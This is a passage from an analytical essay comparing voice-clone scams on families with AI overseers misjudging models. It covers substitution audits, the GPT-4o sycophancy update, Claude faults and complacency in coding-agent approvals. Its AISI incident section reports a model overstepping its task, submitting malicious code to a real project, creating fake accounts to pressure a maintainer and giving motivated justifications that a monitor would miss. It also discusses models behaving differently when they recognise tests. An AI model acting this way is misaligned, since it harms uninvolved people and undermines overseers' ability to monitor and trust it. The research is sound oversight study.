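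Participants' opinions about family emergencies are also weaker evidence than their behaviour. To find out whether an emergency makes a clone more convincing, researchers would need to compare an emergency request with an ordinary one in the same voice from the same number.

Secrecy deserves more attention than it gets in the experiments. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, who often turned to people they trusted for help detecting scams. A scammer who demands secrecy cuts the victim off from this help, however well the victim can judge a voice.

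### Divided attention and urgent voices

Laboratory evidence that pressure makes cloned voices harder to detect is weak. In their experiment with cloned newsreaders' voices, Gohsen and colleagues had each participant judge 24 clips with no other task. Participants judged another 24 while watching a screen where the digit changed every 0.8 seconds, and had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

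Average accuracy was almost the same with and without the extra task, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). But with only 30 participants, the result is still compatible with a real loss of several percentage points. Accuracy on clones also varied more between people when they had the extra task, with the standard deviation rising from 17 to 24 percentage points. Some people may have coped well with the distraction while others did badly, but the increase could also be due to chance.

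Gohsen and colleagues offer three explanations. The digit task may have been too easy, since only 11 participants found judging the clips easier without it. A second task may help some people concentrate. Or watching for digits may draw on working memory, and recognizing a clone on a different kind of attention.

The same people then watched short news videos in which the newsreader spoke off camera, so they couldn't use lip movements as a cue. Their accuracy rose to 75%, significantly higher than in either of the earlier conditions. Everyone did this part last, so practice might have helped, but accuracy had improved only slightly, and not significantly, between the first and second sets of audio clips. Having something else to look at therefore doesn't always make listeners less accurate.

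Participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so we can't learn much about fear from this experiment. It is evidence against the idea that any distraction severely impairs detection, but that is a much weaker claim than the one victims and investigators usually have in mind.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) varied how urgently the speaker talked. They wrote the openings of four scam calls, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two synthetic voices and two American men each delivered two of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The synthetic and human versions had the same hesitations and "ums". Twenty-two listeners judged whether each of the 16 clips was human or AI, or said they were unsure.

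The listeners' average d' was about zero, so they couldn't tell the two kinds of voice apart. The paper describes their accuracy of 37.5% as worse than chance, but this is misleading because the researchers counted every "unsure" as wrong. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes didn't do obviously better, getting 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

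Listeners often took expressive or urgent speech as a sign of a human speaker. More people answered "human" than "AI" for all four urgent synthetic clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. A cloned voice might therefore seem more human when it sounds upset. However, this pattern comes from only eight synthetic clips, and the one that fooled the most people was a calm one about bank fraud.

In Bhatti and colleagues' study, the urgency was in the speaker's voice, and the listeners were under no pressure. The voices were also generic, so nobody could recognise them. The study shows how emotional delivery could make software sound like a person, but not how it could make a stranger sound like Daniel.

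### Impostors with time on their hands

A few famous impostors lasted for months or years, even though the families could meet them and think it over. This suggests that pressure isn't necessary for an impostor to succeed. These cases are also hard to explain by a match with what the families expected, because some of the impostors matched very badly.

Roger Tichborne, heir to an English baronetcy, disappeared at sea in 1854, aged 25. His mother, Lady Tichborne, refused to give up hope and advertised for news of him, including in Australia. In 1866, a butcher from Wagga Wagga claimed to be Roger. People usually call him the Claimant, because his identity was the subject of two long trials.

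The Claimant differed from Roger in obvious ways. Roger had been slim, while the Claimant weighed almost 300 pounds by the middle of 1867. Roger had grown up speaking French, which the Claimant neither spoke nor understood. In a will he made in Australia, the Claimant got Lady Tichborne's first names wrong. Yet when she met him in Paris in January 1867, she accepted him as Roger as soon as she saw his face. She gave him £1,000 a year and supported him until she died in 1868.

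The family's solicitor and doctor also accepted the Claimant, as did several soldiers who had served with Roger, including his former personal servant in the army. Andrew Bogle, who had worked for Roger's uncle for many years, didn't recognise the Claimant at first but soon became convinced and remained so for life. Many people were impressed that the Claimant remembered small details, such as Roger's fishing tackle. The family believed he had picked up such facts from Bogle and others.

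Roger's childhood tutor called the Claimant an impostor, and nearly all the other relatives agreed. Lady Tichborne's brother turned against him because he couldn't speak French. Vincent Gosford, a former steward of the estate, asked him what was in a sealed package Roger had left with him, and the Claimant said he couldn't remember. In 1874, a criminal jury decided he was Arthur Orton, a butcher's son from London, and he received a 14-year sentence for perjury. He confessed in 1895 but withdrew it almost immediately. A few writers still think he might have been Roger.

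Motives as well as errors may explain who believed the Claimant. Lady Tichborne had lost her only other surviving son in February 1866, shortly before she accepted the Claimant's letters, so rejecting him would have left her with no living son. Money may also have influenced those who rejected him, since the title and estate had passed to her infant grandson. A former Tichborne gardener in Sydney acknowledged the Claimant as Roger, then changed his mind when asked to help pay for the voyage home. Most of Arthur Orton's family, whom the Claimant had paid, said they didn't recognise him.

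Frédéric Bourdin, a French impostor, fooled a family more recently. Nicholas Barclay disappeared in San Antonio, Texas, in June 1994, aged 13. Three years later, Bourdin, then 23, claimed to be him. According to the blog post *fake teens v serial teen frederic bourdin* (Swallowing the Camel, 2010), Nicholas's half-sister Carey Gibson flew to Spain to collect Bourdin.

Bourdin had brown eyes, thinning dark hair and a trace of a French accent, while Nicholas had blue eyes and sandy hair. Bourdin said that his captors had changed the colour of his eyes in a chemical experiment, and he planned to say that his Texas accent had faded after three years of speaking a foreign language.

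Bourdin lived with the family for almost five months, according to a summary on IMDb. A private investigator working with a television crew became suspicious in late 1997. In February 1998, the FBI obtained a court order for his fingerprints and DNA, which identified him as Bourdin. He later pleaded guilty to passport fraud and perjury.

The simplest explanation is that the family wanted Nicholas back and did not know how three years of abuse might have changed him. Bourdin has suggested that some relatives knew he was a fraud and went along with him for their own reasons. They have denied this, nobody has been charged over Nicholas's disappearance, and Bourdin has admitted to perjury.

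Both families had a strong reason to hope, and a long absence made large changes believable. Lady Tichborne hadn't seen Roger for almost 14 years. Someone whose grandson rang last Sunday would find it much harder to explain away a new accent or a different face. Urgency can't explain why the families accepted these men for so long, because neither had to decide within minutes. A close likeness can't explain it either.

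The cases also come from a very biased sample, because impostors whom the family turns away immediately don't become famous. The two cases show that people can accept a bad imitation of someone they have known since birth, but not how often they do.

### How much each explanation covers

Experiments without trust or pressure provide the best evidence that a match can mislead people by itself. The viewers who accepted fake photographs of film stars and the listeners who mistook an imitator for Carl Bildt had no personal relationship with the people imitated and were under no time pressure. Such mistakes therefore don't require trust or fear. But these experiments don't show that a match is the main reason grandparents pay scammers, because a real scam call adds affection, fear and instructions to tell no one.

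The explanations apply to different moments of the call. A match, or at least the absence of a glaring mismatch, best explains why the grandmother takes the caller for Daniel. People believe what they are told by default, which explains why she may not think of an impostor and why she listens to a stranger posing as Daniel's lawyer. Her trust in the real Daniel makes the rest of the story easier to believe. Pressure probably matters most after that, when she could still ring his number but doesn't. The evidence that pressure makes her worse at judging the voice is much weaker.

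The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Victims do judge by whether an imitation matches what they expect, but the match need not be good, and some victims may hardly judge at all. The default that Levine describes doesn't depend on affection or fear, so a programmer who uses the same AI model every day can also take its identity for granted without comparing anything. But his theory is about communication between people, so whether she treats a model's output in the same way is a separate question.

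## Three ways a model may not be what its overseers take it for

The fourth premise is that a model can produce the outputs its overseers expect without being what they take it for. This can happen in three ways. In substitution, another model answers under the familiar name. In alteration, an update, a fault or tampering has changed the model. In concealment, the model is the one the overseers have always known, but it behaves differently in situations they haven't seen. Only substitution closely resembles a stranger posing as Daniel.

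### Another model under the same name

Many programmers use a model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to a provider's computers and get text back. They choose and pay for a specific model, but they can't look inside the provider's computers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. It gives the example of a scientist who picks a model for its advertised abilities and unknowingly bases an analysis on a weaker model's output.

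A single answer is poor evidence of which model wrote it. Two models of similar ability can both explain a sorting algorithm correctly, and either of them will word the explanation differently the next time, because models choose their words partly at random. Auditors therefore collect many answers and compare them with answers from a reference model, a copy of the advertised model that they trust. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) sets out one method:

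1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference model, and collects a sample of answers from each.
2. A function, k, scores how alike two answers are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same character.
3. The auditor finds the average score for pairs of answers from the reference model, for pairs from the API, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each.
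4. These averages give a distance between the two sources, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If it is larger than chance would normally produce, the auditor concludes that the API is not serving the reference model in its original form.

For a single prompt, the distance is:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference model, z and z′ are two from the API, and E means the average over many pairs. Suppose that two answers from the reference model match at 60% of positions on average, as do two from the API, but a mixed pair, with one answer from each, matches at only 50%. The distance is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the API were serving the reference model, mixed pairs would also match at 60% and the distance would be zero. The auditor averages the distance over all the prompts. The choice of k matters because a crude score can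 give a distance of zero for two models that differ.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, which takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the reference model for each prompt. The test scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks the words in it, then finds where the API's score falls among the others. If the API is running the reference model, all the answers come from the same model, so over many prompts the API's position should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. A substitute's positions will tend to cluster in one part of the range.

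These tests are harder to interpret because an honest provider's answers can also differ from those of the reference model, even when it runs the right model. One provider may set a higher temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, and another may add its own standing instructions to every prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes such changes from substitution by how the answers differ. A change of settings makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising to the reference model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stay unusual at every temperature.

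The evaluation covered 143,955 responses from real services, including 26 honest services that ran either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two freely downloadable models. The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on any honest service. When a different model had written 10% of the responses in a batch, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Other tests that had to tolerate the same honest settings never detected it with 200 requests.

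Those are good results for a difficult problem, but an alarm would still need checking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services secretly replaced a tenth of their responses. At the rates above, the test would catch about 35 of them but could accuse up to 66 honest services, so most of the alarms could be false. Repeating the test would help, unless something about an honest service triggered the test every time.

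All of these tests also need a trusted reference. Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma and run a copy to use as a reference, but the developers of Claude and ChatGPT keep their main models on their own and their partners' computers. *Model Equality Testing* needs only samples of text, so a customer could save a batch of answers today and compare them with next month's. That could show that the model had changed, but not that the original model was the one advertised.

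The audits measure what a program can detect in hundreds of responses, and none included asking regular users whether they had noticed anything. A programmer who got a much weaker model for every request would probably find out quickly, because it would fail at tasks she gives it every day. If only one response in ten came from a substitute of similar quality, she would have little evidence of the change. *API-TAIL* calls this kind of substitution "invisible in any single response". The fourth premise is therefore plausible for occasional substitution, though the evidence is that software has difficulty detecting it, and people who know the model have not been tested.

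### The update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

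Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and let a small number of users try the new version, and both gave good results. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", to find out how it felt to use. Few people would know a model better than these staff. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy either. The company released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

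After watching usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since described the release as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

The episode is some evidence that familiarity helps. The testers noticed a change that the automated tests had missed, and they didn't explain it away. But they couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and OpenAI trusted its measurements more than their impression. It's also easy to overrate that impression in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and a tester who knew the old version well might have found any of them slightly odd. The company doesn't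 report how many testers had doubts about this update or how often they had doubts about harmless ones, so we know of one hit but have neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d' and c.

The users who tried the update in advance may also have known ChatGPT well, but OpenAI measured whether they liked the answers, not whether the model had changed for the worse. Users have little reason to complain about a change that makes a model more agreeable, so familiarity may be least useful against changes of this kind.

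An outsider who suspected that the model had changed would have had trouble confirming it. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

### Claude's three faults

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about worse answers before the company knew the cause. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports began in August and early September 2025, and the problem looked at first like normal variation in performance. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

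The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the effects of these faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. According to Anthropic's first account of the dates, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), one fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

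According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes. That was more than five weeks after the first fault began. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

In this case, users were right that the model had changed, and the company that made it was slow to notice. Even someone new to Claude could spot some of the evidence, such as stray characters in code. A gradual decline in quality is harder to recognise, and experience probably helped there, because someone who first used Sonnet 4 in late August had nothing to compare it with and might have assumed it had always been like that.

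Users were less reliable at identifying the cause. Anthropic felt it necessary to state in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". A fault, a deliberate cost-saving measure and a switch to a cheaper model can all look to users like worse answers, so anyone who notices a change still has to find out what caused it.

Both episodes count against the fourth premise as it applies to alteration, because expert testers questioned the outputs in one case and ordinary users did in the other. However, we know about these episodes because somebody noticed. An alteration that nobody noticed would leave no complaints and no postmortem, so we can't infer from these two cases what proportion of alterations people catch.

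Neither episode involved tampering, in which someone deliberately changes a model without permission. A fault degrades whatever it happens to affect, but someone who tampered with a model would have a reason to leave its everyday answers alone. One way to tamper with a model is data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in its training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The research, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, suggests that such attacks may be easier than people previously believed.

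### Reports of changes that never happened

The Claude users look perceptive partly because Anthropic later found the faults. To judge how well users detect changes, we would also need to know how often they report a change when there was none. No published study appears to have measured this.

Chance alone must produce some false reports. Suppose a programmer gives a model ten coding tasks a day, and it normally fails one in ten. Even if the model hasn't changed, it will fail three or more tasks on about 7% of days. If a fault doubles the failure rate to one in five, that will happen on about 32% of days. If she reports a decline on each of those days, H is 0.32 and F is 0.07, which gives a d' of about 1 for a day's work. She would still miss the fault on two days out of three, and she would make about two false reports in a month when the model has no fault.

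The number of users makes the problem worse for the company. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had wrongly reported a decline, OpenAI would have received 5,000 mistaken complaints a week. A company can therefore get steady complaints about a model that hasn't changed, so it has to look for a rise above the usual level. This may help explain why the reports about Claude looked like normal variation at first.

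To measure false reports, a provider could tell a group of regular users that their model might change, change it for half of them, and ask everyone each day whether it had changed. Comparing long-standing users with new ones would show how much familiarity affects their answers.

### The same model in another situation

Substitution and alteration both involve a change that an overseer could in principle notice. In concealment, she may be right about everything the model has done in front of her and still be wrong about what it does elsewhere. Concealment doesn't have to be deliberate. It includes cases where the model's good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't carry over to others.

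The best-documented recent example comes from a test that went wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July 2026, during a routine evaluation of AI models' hacking abilities, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had given one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models were off.

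In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, but Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

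*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had simply misunderstood who the maintainer was. When a model's earlier work on a long task gets too long for it to process, a summary replaces the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, using a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it direct questions about the situation.

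With few clarifications, Mythos 5 often answered wrongly when asked whether an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. After about four, it answered correctly more often than not. But the clarifications did not change what it did when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run by preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It stopped in 22 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition therefore had a large effect, unlike facts about the victim, which had none.

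Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

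Many overseers get to know a model mostly by asking it questions and reading its replies. Someone who asked Mythos 5 about attacking a stranger's software, and made the facts clear, would usually have got the right answer and might reasonably have expected the model to act accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have enough information about the training to check this. The study didn't test how well long-standing users could predict the model's actions, so it doesn't measure how wrong they would be, but it does show that knowing how a model answers can be a poor guide to how it acts.

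The model's own reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in models' answers about this. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Every invalid justification favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and thus that the attack was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They cite Anthropic's finding, from a separate incident, that its automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning made it look justified. In AISI's case, the first clue was data leaving its systems, not anything odd in what the model wrote.

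To test whether the attack was a one-off, the researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
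| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. An overseer who saw only that neither attacked would have no reason to expect the models to behave differently from each other if an attack became easier. These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour, so this is more a warning than a finding about GPT-5.5.

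These results all come from hacking challenges, so they don't show that the same models misbehave in ordinary office work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage research. An overseer's good opinion of a model may well be correct for most of what the model does, but it is hard to know where that opinion stops being correct.

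### Models that say they are being tested

Tests like AISI's are supposed to show overseers how a model behaves in situations they would not otherwise see. The tests work only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere, but some models now often write that they are being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that a model may express. One is that its surroundings are simulated. The model might then do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test would make it look more dangerous than it is. The other is that someone is testing its alignment (whether it reliably acts as people intend). It might then behave better than usual, and the test would make it look safer than it is.

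In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra's 32% rate of attempted attacks may therefore overstate how often it would attempt them on the real internet, although its attacks broke the task's rules either way.

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility much more often and rarely or never attacked. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the better behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently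 credit the training. Both explanations could be true, and the published rates can't separate their effects.

A model's statements about whether it is being tested are unreliable in both directions. Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. That share is small, but it means an overseer can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model said nothing was at stake.

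If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, people who know it mainly from tests will overestimate how well it behaves, and more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident.

### The missing original

A voice clone of Daniel imitates a person who exists apart from it. His grandmother has known the real Daniel for years, so the caller differs from the person she remembers, even if she fails to hear the difference. She can also call the real Daniel and ask.

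Substitution also involves an original, the advertised model, and an auditor may be able to get a copy of it. In alteration, the original is an earlier version, and OpenAI could end the GPT-4o episode by bringing that version back. But a particular user may never have used the original. If a provider has always served a substitute, its users will remember the substitute, and every later answer will match what they remember.

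In concealment, there may be no separate original that the model is imitating. A programmer who has used Mythos 5 every day since its release remembers it accurately, and the model that attacked the maintainer is the one she remembers. Even if she flawlessly compared its next answer with all its previous ones, she would find nothing wrong, because the model has not changed. Her mistake would be to assume that it behaves in unfamiliar situations as it does in the ones she knows.

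A closer human parallel would be a grandson who is kind to his grandmother every Sunday and steals from his employer during the week. She recognises him correctly, and she could confirm that he is Daniel by dialling his own number, but she would learn nothing about the thefts. Likewise, an identity check can establish that an API is serving the real Mythos 5, but that is no reassurance if the model itself is the problem.

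The main weakness in the comparison between families and overseers is that experiments on cloned voices and synthetic faces provide almost no evidence about concealment. They measure how well people detect a difference between a voice or face and the one they remember, and concealment involves no such difference. They are relevant to substitution and, to some extent, to alteration. Experiments on friends who lie are more relevant to concealment because the friend's identity is not in doubt, and in those experiments people who knew the liar sometimes detected lies better than strangers did.

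Overseers are no safer when there is no original being imitated. A grandmother with a sharper ear might catch a voice clone, but a programmer who better remembered a model's usual answers would be no closer to knowing what it does in a situation she has never seen. More varied experience would help her. A month of watching the model work on long tasks with real obstacles could teach her more about this risk than years of asking it questions.

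Unlike a family, she can also rerun the same situation many times to see what the model does. AISI ran Mythos 5 from the same point in the same task 225 times, 25 times at each of nine levels ranging from no clarifications to all 16. How much she learns from this will depend on whether the model treats the rerun as real.

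## Whether experience with a model makes overseers less watchful

The third premise is that overseers who know a model judge it by whether it matches what they expect, as a grandmother judges a familiar voice. A programmer who reads and tests every line of a model's code doesn't judge it this way, but she is more likely to once she stops reading closely. The premise therefore depends partly on whether people check a model less as they get used to it.

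### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually worked well. It tends to build up gradually. For example, a programmer at first reads every change a model makes, but begins to skim because the reading takes time and turns up few problems. Skimming seems to work just as well, because the model is still nearly always right. She has no sign that her checking has got worse until an error gets through and causes trouble.

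Checking less can be reasonable when a model makes fewer errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of every 1,000 changes wrong and the programmer catches 80% of these errors, so 10 get through. A better model then gets only five wrong. She checks less carefully and catches 40% of them, but only three get through.

Her checking habits become dangerous if the model changes and she keeps them. If the provider secretly substitutes a model as unreliable as the first one, there will again be 50 errors in 1,000 changes. At her current rate she will miss 30 of them, three times as many as when she started the job. Complacency matters for the argument about overseers because she has adjusted her checking to the model she believes she is using.

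The problem is older than language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes earlier findings from aviation and from tasks in which people monitor a system. People overlooked problems that an automated system didn't flag, and acted on its incorrect advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of omission and commission. A programmer makes an error of omission if she misses a security hole because the model didn't mention it. She makes an error of commission if she accepts the model's false statement that a bug is fixed.

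People can also trust a system too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms. The aim is therefore to match trust to the system's reliability, which is hard if that reliability can change without notice.

### Experiments on people who review AI output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If months of good results make a programmer think better of a model, the second finding suggests that she will correct its mistakes less often. But the experiment compared people with different attitudes, and didn't follow anyone as their attitude changed.

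In some settings, people fairly rarely accept an AI's wrong advice outright. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task. Participants made their own identification before seeing an AI recommendation. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other.

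Those rates may have been low partly because participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI recommendation when they are asked to decide before seeing it. Programmers who review a model's code have rarely written their own version first. The West Point experiment also tested only errors of commission, whereas much of an overseer's work is finding problems that nobody has pointed out.

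In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people again guessed the answer to a question, then saw a language model's guess and could revise their own. They moved towards the model's guess, though less strongly when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad. But there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. Some participants also saw arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. The arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped when the model's guess was wrong.

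People may take more care when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited participants from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts and suitable tasks.

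This is good evidence against assuming that professionals behave like hurried online workers. But someone can be an expert in a subject without being familiar with a model. A doctor in one of these studies might have been using the AI system for the first time, and so would have had no chance to become complacent about it.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Records of real use come closer to the premise because they cover people who have worked with one product for months. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a Claude model edits files and runs commands for the user. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is more time than many people spend with their grandchildren.

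Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had told it not to. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or has a question, or when the user interrupts it.

| What users did | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
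| Let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically | About 20% of sessions (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% of sessions (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Interrupted Claude while it was working | 5% of turns (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval, together with the rise in interruptions, as a shift in strategy, although the first change on its own looks like complacency. On this view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they inspect every action in advance, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may give less attention to routine file edits and more to the moments that matter.

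The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users who approve every action automatically can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while users who are asked about each action can also refuse permission. Suppose a new user gets three permission requests per turn and refuses 3% of requests, the average rate Anthropic later published for all users. She will refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns. If she also interrupts in 5% of turns, she will step in during about 13% of them, compared with 9% for an experienced user who gets no requests and can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore become more frequent while users step in less often overall.

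Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Some users already had enough help, and others wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

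The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case experience may not explain the difference between them and new users. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

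Less intervention can also go with better results. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct, although Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures.

These figures can't settle which reading is right, because they measure how often users stepped in, not how often they should have. Experienced users could be missing more errors than new users, or fewer.

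### How often people approve

In August 2026, "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In support of the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. About 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

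Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention. An approval rate of 97% doesn't establish this by itself, because if only one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which fits the idea that they save their attention for larger decisions. But they may have rejected plans for other reasons, such as changing their minds about what they wanted.

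Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no harmful effect.)

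Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human review would have added very little to the automated check.

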